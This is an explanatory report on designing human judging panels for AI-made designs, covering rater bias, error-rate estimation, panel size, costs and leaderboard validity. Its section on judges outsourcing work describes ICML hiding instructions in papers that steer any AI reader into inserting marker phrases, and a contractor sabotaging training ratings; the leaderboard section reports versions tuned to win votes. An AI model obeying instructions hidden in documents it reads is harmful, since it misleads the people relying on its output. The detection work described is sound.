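Tool A is better once the model adjusts for who judged each tool, even though tool B has better raw scores. The adjustment depends entirely on the 100 checkouts that both designers judged. If no shared work linked the designers, either directly or through other judges, the strict designer's low scores could be due to tool A being bad just as easily as to the designer being strict.

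Markers differ in severity even when the marking seems almost mechanical. Eckes (2020) had nine regular markers and one expert score 200 people's short answers in a listening test. The markers differed significantly in severity, although less than markers of writing or speaking usually do. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, correct for such differences in the human ratings that developers use to evaluate AI.

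Judges also distort scores in ways other than severity. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) shows how to look for four of these: using only the middle of the scale, scoring at random, letting one impression affect the scores on every criterion (the halo effect), and being severe only towards some kinds of work. Subtracting a single number for each judge doesn't fix any of them. For example, if a designer is harsh only on dark themes, this correction will leave their scores for dark checkouts too low and make their scores for light ones too high.

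The basic model also assumes that a judge's severity stays the same throughout the job. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) instead lets severity and consistency depend on the order in which a judge sees the work. More flexible models generally need more data, which a small panel may not provide.

Researchers disagree about what to do when the scores don't fit the model. Many statisticians would choose a more flexible model. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), the Rasch tradition instead treats a poor fit as information about the judges, the items or the quality being measured. The Rasch approach has an advantage for a design panel because, as with the Bradley–Terry model, a poor fit may mean that the designers want different things, and a more flexible model could obscure that disagreement.

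### Estimating error rates without known answers

The statistical method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 suits verdicts that fall into categories, such as "ship" and "don't ship". It estimates how often each judge is wrong, even though nobody has told it which verdicts are right:

1. Take the majority's verdict on each checkout as a first guess at the truth.
2. Use that guess to estimate how often each judge approves good checkouts and how often they reject bad ones.
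3. Recalculate the probability that each checkout is good, giving more weight to the more accurate judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the results stop changing.

Suppose half of all checkouts are good and, by the method's estimate, a strict designer approves 50% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. If this designer approves a checkout, the probability that it is good is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If the designer rejects it, the probability is still 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. The designer's approvals are therefore strong evidence and the rejections much weaker evidence, but a simple majority vote gives them equal weight.

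The method can even use a saboteur's votes. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies described to Cox (2026) either choosing between outputs at random or picking the worst one on purpose. Random votes carry no information, but votes from someone who reliably picks the worse option are as informative as an honest judge's once the method reverses them. This works only if most of the other judges are honest. The votes would look the same if every judge were usually wrong and every verdict were the opposite of the truth, so the analyst must assume that the judges are better than chance overall.

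In its basic form, the method treats all the checkouts in a category as equally easy to judge. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for how hard an item is, how well it separates good judges from bad ones, and how easily someone could guess the answer. Without them, a designer who happened to get the hardest checkouts might look careless.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. If four out of five designers regularly overlook hidden delivery charges, the method will estimate a high error rate for the fifth, who notices them, and give that designer's votes less weight. Only evidence from outside the panel can correct this, which is why hidden reference items are still useful alongside the statistics.

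### Objections to calibrating judges

Training judges to agree may erase differences the retailer should know about. Suppose two designers out of five like dense layouts, as many customers do, and learn in practice rounds that their colleagues mark such layouts down. If they adjust their scores to fit in, agreement will rise and the panel will become less representative. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a paper on data labeling by people, calls the "ground truth" in such work an illusion in its full title.

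The usual view is that calibration should change what judges notice and how they use the scale, but not what they like. A designer might lower a score because they spotted a hidden charge they had missed, or only because everyone else did. Organisers can partly distinguish these cases by recording scores before the discussion and asking for a reason whenever one changes. They can also look for groups of judges who differ in what they like, instead of training everyone to agree. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* does this for people who judged whether texts were racist, sorting them into clusters with similar perspectives and giving each text a separate score for each cluster.

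This reply works well for clear faults but less well for borderline cases, such as a crowded page that could be a mistake or a style. In practice, whoever writes the training material usually decides which it is.

The other main objection is that reference items require known right answers, and the panel was needed because there was no source of them. If the organisers already know which checkouts are good, it isn't obvious why they need judges. Part of the answer is that they can test severity and consistency without right answers, by comparing judges with each other and with their own repeat judgments. They need known answers only to test accuracy and confidence, and only for a small sample of the work.

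The retailer could get that sample by damaging good checkouts, as Gao and colleagues did with websites, by using pairs it has already compared in an A/B test, or by using pairs on which several senior designers agreed independently. Deliberate damage is often obvious, though, so a designer can spot all of it and still be no help with close calls. An A/B test usually measures little besides purchases. A test based on senior designers' opinions measures how well a judge agrees with them, and they may be wrong.

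Han and colleagues warn that the "gold standards" used in machine learning are often biased and almost always noisy. If 10% of the retailer's reference answers are wrong, a perfect judge will score only 90%. A pass mark of 95% would reject that judge and favour people who share the organisers' mistakes. When several good judges fail the same reference item, it makes sense to re-examine the item before retraining the judges.

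### Judges who hand the task to an AI model

Calibration is pointless if the person being tested passes the work to an AI model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that AI had helped to write 33% to 46% of the summaries, depending on the confidence threshold they set for their detector. They had only 46 summaries, so the confidence intervals ranged from 20% to 61%, and they had deliberately chosen a task that is laborious for people and easy for AI. A larger study by the same group, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found a rate of about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to do so roughly halved that rate.

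Newer studies show that the rate depends heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found a similar figure for Prolific, about 9% of 928 participants, by comparing their keystroke counts with the length of their answers.

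Both of those studies looked at written answers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) took a wider view, linking 408 Prolific workers' donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 of their submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. The rate didn't rise over the period. It may be somewhat too low because about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. But all 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they are probably more likely than other workers to rely on it.

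About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers from a fixed range, and a designer's vote takes the same form. Because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, a design panel could by chance hire one or two people who use AI for much of their work.

Professional judges also use AI when they aren't supposed to. ICML, the machine learning conference, let its 2026 reviewers say whether they were willing to work without AI. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. The rate among reviewers who had agreed not to use it was higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to. Cox reports that contractors have lost their jobs for using AI while rating and improving ChatGPT's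 answers, and one of them said that people were "let go for it all the time".

The ICML organisers caught these reviewers by hiding an instruction in each paper, which only an AI model would notice, to include two phrases in the review. The organisers had picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would be extremely unlikely to use both by accident. But the trick was public knowledge for most of the review period, and it mainly catches people who paste a model's answer without reading it carefully. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), one critic calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review untouched.

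Unusually fast completion is a less reliable sign of AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers online, and 28 of the 44 who had noticed AI use mentioned it as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Copying the question and pasting in outside text was a much better sign. When copy and paste were blocked on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless or irrelevant answers.

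Most of these methods need written text, which a design vote doesn't produce. Prolific's AI detector, for example, checks only open-ended answers. Hidden repeats won't help much, since an AI model may well be more consistent than a person. The organisers could ask for a short typed reason with some votes, watch a few sessions over a shared screen, or give the same pairs to popular AI models and look for a judge who agrees with one model far more than with any other judge. However, such a judge might simply share the model's taste.

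Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining signs from many tasks to find the few workers who use AI often. Researchers had approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions. These included all 60 that violated a clear ban on AI and had a payment decision, so a ban alone gives workers little reason to comply. An internal document that Cox obtained similarly tells OpenAI's contractors not to trust AI detectors when checking each other's work and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue".

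## How many judges are needed and what they cost

Even an honest, well-calibrated designer is unreliable on close calls, so the retailer needs to ask several. Judging one checkout reliably can take a dozen designers, but reliably ranking the AI tools that produced hundreds of checkouts may take only one designer per checkout.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose each designer's score for a checkout is the checkout's quality plus an error unrelated to the other designers' errors. Averaging the scores cancels part of the error, because some scores are too high and others too low. The average of k scores has 1/k of the error variance of a single score, while the differences in quality between checkouts stay the same.

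The reliability of a single judge, r, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. If r is 0.25, the variance is one part quality and three parts error. Averaging five designers cuts the three parts to 0.6, and quality then makes up 1/1.6 of the total, or about 0.62. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910:

R_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

R_k is also the correlation to expect between the average scores of two separate panels of k judges. In DesignPref, where 20 designers compared app screens, kappa was 0.248. Using that figure as r gives:

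| Judges | Reliability of the panel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 13 | 0.81 |
| 28 | 0.90 |

Twelve designers fall just short of 0.8, so it takes thirteen. Getting from there to 0.9 takes another fifteen.

Kappa only approximates r. Wong and Paritosh (2022) point out in *k-Rater Reliability* that the formula holds for one measure of reliability, the intraclass correlation, and for averages. They know of no equivalent for majority votes, and the difference can be large.

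DesignPref's kappa is about what would result if each designer chose the right answer 75% of the time, or if all the designers agreed on a quarter of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. The formula correctly predicts the reliability of the panel's vote share in both cases. But if panels report only which design won, two panels of thirteen would agree with a kappa of 0.91 in the first case and only 0.25 in the second, because the majority of thirteen random choices is no more repeatable than a single random choice. The retailer should therefore record the vote count, such as seven to six, as well as the winner.

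In AUV-Bench, three professional web designers rated each page on eight qualities. Deng and colleagues report a single-rating reliability of 0.329 for the least reliable quality and 0.431 for the most reliable. From these, the formula predicts 0.595 and 0.694 for the average of three ratings, and the reported figures are 0.596 and 0.694. This match confirms only the arithmetic, because both pairs of figures come from the same ratings and mathematicians have shown that the two calculations are equivalent on average.

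Testing the formula properly requires a second panel. Wong and Paritosh twice repeated a well-known study in which 13 people rated how similar the two words were in each of 353 pairs. Single ratings from the two repeats agreed with an alpha of 0.574. Averages of 13 ratings agreed with an alpha of 0.940, close to the formula's prediction of 0.946. The formula also predicted the results well from only two ratings per pair, so a small pilot can indicate how big a panel needs to be. But people agree about the meanings of words much more than designers agree about screens, and nobody seems to have run the same test with a design panel.

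### What a bigger panel can't correct

The Spearman–Brown formula counts anything the judges have in common as quality. If designers share a fondness for large photographs, adding more designers to the panel makes its ratings more reliable but doesn't reduce that bias.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the variance of an average of n judgements when any two of them have a correlation of ρ:

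Var = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. Otherwise it never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.1 between the judges' errors, ten judges are worth about five independent ones, a hundred are worth about nine, and no panel of any size is worth more than ten.

Even tiny correlations between votes matter when the difference between two tools is small. Lee calculates that it takes about 1,050 independent votes to reliably detect that one tool wins 55% of the time. A correlation of 0.0001 raises this to 1,174, and at 0.001 no number of votes is enough. These figures assume the worst case, in which every pair of votes is correlated.

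Lee found that correlation between votes had almost no effect on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a question and vote on answers from two unnamed AI models. But Lee looked for correlation between votes on the same question, and visitors rarely repeat a question. Five designers who trained together and judge the same 30 briefs have much more in common than those visitors do. Recruiting from different backgrounds helps, but it can't remove a bias that most of the profession shares.

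### More judges or more tasks

To rank AI tools, the retailer needs enough briefs as well as enough judges. One tool may be good at checkouts for clothes shops and bad at checkouts for airlines, and fifty designers judging a single brief would never discover this. The variance of one tool's measured win rate over another is roughly:

Var = σ_t² / N + σ_j² / J + σ_e² / (N K)

N is the number of briefs, J the number of different judges, and K the number of judgements per brief. σ_t² measures how much the true win rate varies between briefs, σ_j² measures how much it varies between judges, and σ_e² measures the remaining noise in a single vote. More briefs reduce the first term, more judges reduce the second, and any extra judgement reduces the third.

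Suppose the three variances are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.20, and the retailer can afford 600 judgements. These numbers are made up but plausible for two evenly matched tools, where one tool's true win rate might vary by about 20 points between briefs and 10 points between judges.

| Plan | Briefs term | Judges term | Noise term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 briefs, all seen by the same 20 judges | 0.0013 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 4.7 points |
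| 120 briefs, all seen by the same 5 judges | 0.0003 | 0.0020 | 0.0003 | 5.2 points |
| 600 briefs, one judge each, 20 judges in total | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 3.0 points |

Extra spending helps most when it reduces the largest term, so the first plan needs more briefs and the second needs more judges. The third plan is best because it has plenty of both. However, no two of its judges see the same brief, so it can't measure agreement between them, and some overlap is still worth paying for.

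The third plan also assumes that briefs cost nothing. If writing one brief costs c_t and one judgement costs c_j, and the pool of judges is large, the best number of judgements per brief is:

K = √( (c_t / c_j) × (σ_e² / σ_t²) )

With the variances above, K is about two if a brief costs the same as a judgement, and ten if a brief costs twenty times as much.

Evidence from translation supports spreading a fixed number of ratings over more documents. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators judged each document, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. They measured how often a repeat of a study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that had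 differed significantly the first time. Rating n documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each.

Rankings were much more stable when the same translator judged every system's version of a document. For German, this roughly doubled the chance that a repeat would confirm the result. A design panel that scores checkouts one at a time should have the same designer score every tool's answer to a brief, so that the designer's severity affects every tool alike.

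Other studies also favoured covering more items over judging each one more thoroughly. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), judges checked whether cited passages supported AI-written answers. The organisers lacked the resources to check every citation, so they checked only the first one for each sentence and covered more topics. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this trade-off on emotion labels for conversations. A second extra vote on the same item improved predictions less than half as much as the first extra vote. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer.

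Paying for more tasks isn't always better than paying for more judges per task. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings based on real judgements of offensive and toxic comments. When they compared two models by counting which was closer to the human average on each item, adding items helped most. When they compared the average size of the models' errors, adding raters per item helped most, and even with 1,000 items they needed at least 25 raters per item to get a significant result. The methods differ because a slight change in a model's error can shift its average without changing which model is closer on that item.

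A retailer that counts wins should therefore usually buy more briefs, and one that needs an accurate score for each checkout should buy more judges. Homan and colleagues ignored that the same person rates many items. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

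### How many votes separate two tools

The total number of votes depends mainly on how close the tools are. Lee uses a standard formula for comparing two systems:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is how far the true win rate is from 50%, and n is the number of independent votes, not counting ties, needed for a 90% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting the difference takes about 66 votes if a tool wins 70% of the time, 263 if it wins 60%, and 1,052 if it wins 55%.

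UI-Bench collected about 90 votes for each pair of website builders. One pair's votes alone are enough to detect a split of about 67 to 33, but not one much closer to even. Pooling results across all ten tools helps somewhat in detecting smaller differences. Lee argues that when a study finds no difference, it usually had too few votes, and organisers shouldn't conclude that the systems are equally good.

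Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate δ before setting the budget. A pilot is useful for spotting hopeless comparisons, but with 50 votes its standard error is seven percentage points. A tool with a true win rate of 56% could easily win 62% of the pilot votes. The formula would then give 183 votes when the retailer needs about 730. It is safer to decide what difference would change the retailer's choice of tool, then budget for enough votes to detect it.

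### What the judging costs

Most of the cost of a panel is the time judges spend inspecting the work. The designers' TASTE dataset is a fairly cheap example, because a designer can take in two posters in seconds. Zhu and colleagues paid a flat fee that averaged about $90 an hour. Five designers worked about 13 hours each and the other five about 16:

- (5 × 13) + (5 × 16) = 145 hours
- 145 × $90 = $13,050
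- 9 criteria × 80 briefs × 5 designers × 6 pairs = 21,600 comparisons
- $13,050 / 21,600 = about $0.60 per comparison

That is one comparison every 24 seconds, including the time to read the briefs and learn the task. The price per comparison slightly understates the cost of the information, because six comparisons of the same four images give less information than six separate ones. Zhu and colleagues also found no circular choices in any designer's rankings, which is surprising for people who disagree so much, so the software may have inferred some results from others. The cost of ranking four images, about $3.60, is a safer guide. Neither figure includes recruitment, the pilot studies or the researchers' own time.

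Professional deliverables such as reports and spreadsheets are far more expensive to judge. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, contains tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experts in each occupation compare AI models' work with a human professional's on 220 of the tasks. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. A comparison took over an hour on average:

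- 3 attempts × 3 experts = 9 comparisons per task
- 220 × 9 = 1,980 comparisons per model
- 1,980 × more than 1 hour = more than 1,980 expert hours per model

This is about a year of full-time work for one person. At $90 an hour it would cost at least $178,000 per model, and Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models. The real total may be lower if experts ranked several models' work in one sitting, since they would have read the source files only once.

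At the same hourly rate, a GDPval comparison costs at least 150 times as much as a comparison of two posters because it takes longer. GDPval's tasks are also expensive to make, so it makes sense to collect several judgements on each. A professional needs seven hours on average to do one, and each task went through about five human reviews.

The retailer's checkouts fall between these extremes. If comparing two sets of screens takes five minutes, each comparison costs $7.50 at $90 an hour. Detecting a 60% win rate would then cost about $2,000, and detecting a 55% win rate about $7,900.

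The question format also affects how long judging takes. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) measured how long people took to judge summaries and how close their results came to those of the full study. For judging coherence, ranking the summaries was more efficient than rating them. It was less efficient for judging repetition, because most summaries had so little repetition that people struggled to rank them.

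### Choosing informative pairs

Adaptive pairing saves money by skipping comparisons with predictable results, such as those between a checkout that has nearly always won and one that has nearly always lost.

*Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method called ASAP. It keeps an estimate of each item's quality and of that estimate's uncertainty. For each promising pair, it calculates how much each possible result would change the estimates, weights those changes by the probability of each result, and picks the pairs with the largest expected change. It chooses pairs in batches so that several judges can work at once, and each batch includes every item so that none is neglected.

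In a simulation with 200 items, ASAP reached a set level of accuracy after 7,065 comparisons, while the next-best method needed 10,550. At five seconds per comparison, that is 9.8 hours of judging compared with 14.6. Comparing every pair once would take 19,900 comparisons. With 20 items, ASAP took 40 minutes compared with two hours. The simulated judges behaved as ASAP's model assumes, which gave it an advantage, but it also did best on real votes about image and video quality.

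Other attempts have saved much less. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) tried another adaptive method and found almost no difference in accuracy from simply counting wins. The adaptive method also had to wait for earlier results before choosing the next pair. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a sampling method for choosing which AI models to compare, but a retailer with ten tools has only 45 pairs, so it has less to gain. Lee also shows that concentrating votes on particular kinds of brief doesn't help when the difference between two tools is spread evenly across briefs. It can help when the tools differ on only a few kinds.

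Adaptive pairing can also make a ranking look more reliable than it is, as Bramley and Wheadon's simulations of school marking showed. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, propose a measure of reliability that organisers can calculate as the votes come in. In their simulations it rose with the accuracy of the ranking, so it could help organisers decide when to stop collecting votes, but they haven't yet shown that this works with real judges.

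### Stopping early

The simplest way to stop early is to ask designers one at a time until a majority is decided, which in a panel of five takes three matching votes. On the designers' vote splits in the TASTE dataset, this would have taken an average of 3.9 votes per pair instead of five. This method uses 22% fewer votes and doesn't change any majority, but it loses the exact vote share.

Larger savings carry some risk of a different verdict. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) had about 20 people judge whether one speaker in a news interview was paraphrasing another, then simulated adding people to each item only until enough of them agreed. An average of 6.8 people per item was enough to match the full group's majority at least 90% of the time. Most items needed three people, and hard ones took up to 15. This rule did better than giving every item the same number of people.

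A design panel might save less, because designers disagree so often that many pairs would reach the maximum number of votes. Some of those pairs are probably near-ties, and if the retailer would be happy with either design, it can stop paying for more votes.

Stopping a comparison of two tools as soon as the result looks significant increases the risk of finding a false difference. If the tools are equally good, a single test at the 5% threshold has a 5% chance of finding one. Testing five times at equal intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises this to about 14%. Organisers who want to check along the way need to set a stricter threshold in advance.

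### Using experts only for hard cases

Another option is to have cheaper judges look at everything and send experts only the cases on which those judges disagree. Whether this saves money depends on how often they disagree. Suppose two junior designers compare every pair of checkouts and disagree on 37.6% of them, as the designers in DesignPref did. Having a senior designer judge those pairs at $7.50 each adds an average of $2.82 per pair. If the juniors earn $30 an hour, together they cost $5 per pair, and the total of $7.82 is more than the $7.50 it would cost to have the senior designer judge everything. If they earn $12 an hour, the total falls to $4.82, which is 36% less than using the senior designer alone.

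The closest measured result uses an AI model as the cheap judge. In *ACT as Human* (2025), the AI labels the data, a second step estimates which labels are probably wrong, and people check those. If the AI labels 20% of the items wrongly, people would ideally check 20% of them. The second step misses some errors, so models trained on the resulting labels did slightly worse than models trained on fully correct ones. Checking an additional 10% nearly closed the gap in four of six datasets. Such savings depend on the cheap judge being right most of the time, and no AI judge that Zhu and colleagues tested came close to that on graphic design.

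Two junior designers may agree only because both missed the same fault, so the retailer should also send the senior designer a random sample of the cases they agreed on. Organisers can also combine a few human verdicts with many scores from an AI model.

### Delay, fatigue and new models

Panels also take time to assemble. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of experience, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Twenty experts working ten hours a week would then need about ten weeks to complete 1,980 hours of grading, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Graphic design is quicker. Zhu and colleagues' designers finished within a week of the end of the pilot studies.

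Hiring fewer judges for more hours simplifies recruitment but risks tiring them. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the designers who judged style each ranked 400 sets of four images in about 16 hours. A countdown kept them on each brief for 20 seconds unless they said they were ready sooner, which may have discouraged rushing. But the study didn't measure whether their choices became less careful over the week. Organisers can randomise the order for each judge, so that tired judges aren't always ranking the same designs, and can check the hidden repeats for signs of tiredness.

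Giving every judge an equal share of the work prevents one fast judge from dominating the result. Riley and colleagues recommend this, although equal shares made their German rankings more stable and their Chinese rankings less stable. They suspect that the Chinese raters' judgements of individual documents were too noisy, and they also advise clearer guidelines and better training.

Much of this cost recurs with every new model. Comparing an eleventh tool with the ten already in UI-Bench, on all 30 briefs at three votes each, would take 900 new votes. The Bradley–Terry model can reduce this number, because comparing the new tool with a few well-measured ones is enough to place it on the scale. But the old results must still apply, and people's expectations may have changed since. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards have risen, based on blind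 votes from Chatbot Arena, where the public repeatedly judged many fixed versions of models over many months. A checkout that designers would have shipped last year might fail today. If the retailer wants to know whether a new tool is good enough, as well as whether it beats the old ones, it should have the panel rejudge some of last year's checkouts, mixed in with the new ones.

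## Whether the panel's verdict tracks real quality

A large, experienced panel can agree closely and still be wrong about which checkout works better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen people who had run A/B tests for at least two years predicted the results of 50 past tests. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.53, about twice that of the designers in DesignPref. But only 48.5% of their predictions were right, no better than guessing, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

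Adding more people like them wouldn't have helped. The correlation between any two people's answers was 0.54, so the fifteen gave about as much information as 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8, independent judges. They seem to have shared beliefs about what makes people buy, and those beliefs didn't help them predict these results. But with only fifty tests, the confidence interval for kappa between their predictions and the real results reaches 0.17, or about 58% accuracy, so they may have had a little skill.

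This is evidence against using the fifteen to forecast sales, but it might not matter to a design agency that wants to know which page other designers would admire. The retailer has to decide whose idea of quality it cares about before it can ask whether a panel measures it.

### Designers, customers or the public

Professional designers notice problems that most shoppers never meet, such as an address form that rejects foreign postcodes, and can explain how to fix them. They also know what clients will accept, so they are well suited to judge which site a professional would deliver, the question Jung and colleagues asked in UI-Bench. But designers may judge a site differently from its customers, for example by marking down a checkout for looking dated when regular customers like it because they know where everything is.

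Customers are an obvious choice of panel for a checkout page, since it exists for them. They can say that a form annoyed them, but they usually can't tell whether it handles their card details carelessly or whether another layout would have been quicker. Their tastes also vary by group. *Quantifying Visual Preferences Around the World* (Reinecke and Gajos, 2014) is based on 2.4 million ratings of websites' visual appeal, collected from nearly 40,000 people. Women liked colourful sites more than men did, highly educated people generally liked them less, and Russians preferred simpler pages.

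In *PerceptUI*, Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to predict how a particular person would rate a website, using data from the same project. The model predicted the exact rating on a nine-point scale 35.5% of the time when given a generic description of a person, and 43.5% of the time when given the person's real profile. A shop whose customers are mostly pensioners therefore has good reason not to rely on a panel of young designers or young shoppers.

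The general public is the cheapest source of votes. Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM as a UI Judge*, paid $75 for 500 crowd workers to rate an interface on nine qualities, or 15 cents a person. Almost all the ratings were high. On a seven-point scale for how easy an interface looked to use, three groups of screens averaged 6.20, 6.21 and 6.21. Professionals made these screens, so they may all have been good, but a retailer choosing between two decent checkouts would learn little from such similar scores.

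How much experts and lay people disagree depends on what they are judging. Jung and colleagues found only moderate agreement between expert and lay taste in design. In writing, the gap can be wide. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and ordinary readers compared passages without knowing who wrote them. When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers gave mixed verdicts. Both groups' preferences shifted towards the AI passages after the researchers further trained a model on an author's complete works.

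Expertise seems to help less in predicting what people will do. Marpipe, a company that sells ad testing, showed more than 750 marketing professionals five pairs of ads and asked which ad in each pair had performed better. They were right 52% of the time, and people outside marketing were right 53% of the time. Five pairs are too few to support a general conclusion, and Marpipe has a commercial interest in a low score, but the result is consistent with that for the fifteen practitioners.

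For a checkout, it makes sense to have designers look for faults and then have customers choose between the versions that pass. If the two groups disagree about a version, the retailer should find out why before counting votes, because the designers may have seen a problem that the customers haven't run into yet.

### Public voting sites

Design Arena, which opened in 2025, collects the public's votes on AI-made designs. A visitor requests a design, such as a bakery website, and several unnamed AI models each make one. The visitor then compares the results two at a time and votes for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, much as Chatbot Arena does for text. It gets far more votes than an invited panel, and covers requests that researchers might not have thought to include. But the person voting on a bakery website usually isn't its designer or customer,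 and may never look at it again.

The best-known criticism of public leaderboards is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), in which Singh, Nan and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena let a few large companies test many unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models that anyone can download together received less than a third. This data could help a developer train a model to win votes.

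Private testing inflates the best score even when every version is equally good. Among 27 equally good versions, the highest-scoring one will on average appear about two standard errors better than it is. If the standard error is 10 Elo points, luck alone adds about 20 points.

The organisers replied that any developer could submit versions for testing, that their policy had been public since 2024, and that it isn't unfair if one company chooses to test more than another. They also objected to the evidence about training on the site's data because that experiment measured the gain with an AI judge on a fixed set of 500 prompts, without any public votes.

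This answers the charge of favouritism better than the charge that the scores mislead. Fresh votes on the released model would remove the luck from its score, but not the effect of choosing the version voters like best. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena, while the downloadable version ranked around thirtieth. Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and its answers were long and full of emoji. The organisers said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules.

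Someone who only wants to know what voters like could argue that the experimental version deserved its place. But the retailer wants to know what will serve its shoppers, and a company that privately tested 27 design models would mainly learn which gradients and animations win votes from casual visitors.

### Guessing which design won

The organisers can check judges directly against past A/B tests by showing the judges both versions of a page and counting how often they choose the one that did better with real customers.

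Results vary widely. Ron Kohavi asked more than 200 practitioners to guess the results of eight tests and offered a prize for six right answers. According to *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, nobody won it, and the average score was 2.3, about what guessing at random would give. GoodUI's *Beyond Opinions About Opinions* reports better results from a website where visitors choose which of two versions won: about 59% of 70,149 guesses were right. In one of Kohavi's classes, where people could also choose "no real difference", about 48% of some 700 guesses were right, compared with 33% by chance.

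The choice of tests probably explains part of this spread. Kohavi picks tests for the class partly because they are hard to guess, while some of the tests on the website may be widely known. GoodUI also sells access to test results, so it benefits if people believe past tests help predict new ones. It discloses this, and most of its data came from others.

Accuracy also varied widely around the website's average, from 13% of guesses on one test to 94% on another. The majority of five independent judges will be right about 2% of the time if each judge has a 13% chance of being right, and almost always if each has a 94% chance. A bigger panel is therefore more likely to return the popular belief about design, whether or not that belief is true.

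A panel can be right well over half the time and still do worse than someone who always gives the same answer. In GoodUI's *Experiment Estimation Study*, over 100 professionals made 1,391 estimates of how much a change had helped or hurt in 13 completed tests. They got the direction right about 64% of the time. But 10 of the 13 real effects were positive, so someone who always predicted an improvement would have been right about 77% of the time. When the change had made things worse, the typical estimate was 3.5 percentage points too high.

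Averaging five people's estimates reduced the typical error from 2.8 points to 2.3, and larger groups did no better. Estimates were too optimistic by about 0.7 points on average, regardless of group size. Years of experience made hardly any difference, and designers did about as well as engineers and product managers. People who had seen a similar test before did slightly better, with a typical error of 2.5 points compared with 3.2 for those who hadn't.

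WiserUI-Bench (Jeon and colleagues, 2025) gives AI models the same kind of test, using 300 pairs of interface images with known A/B winners. It shows a model each pair in both orders. Bougie and colleagues report that GPT-5 chose the winner 34% of the time when it came first and 90% of the time when it came second, so it mostly picked the second image. It was right in both orders on 31% of pairs. These figures imply that it chose the loser in both orders on about 7% of pairs, so when GPT-5 chose the same design in both orders, it was right about four times out of five.

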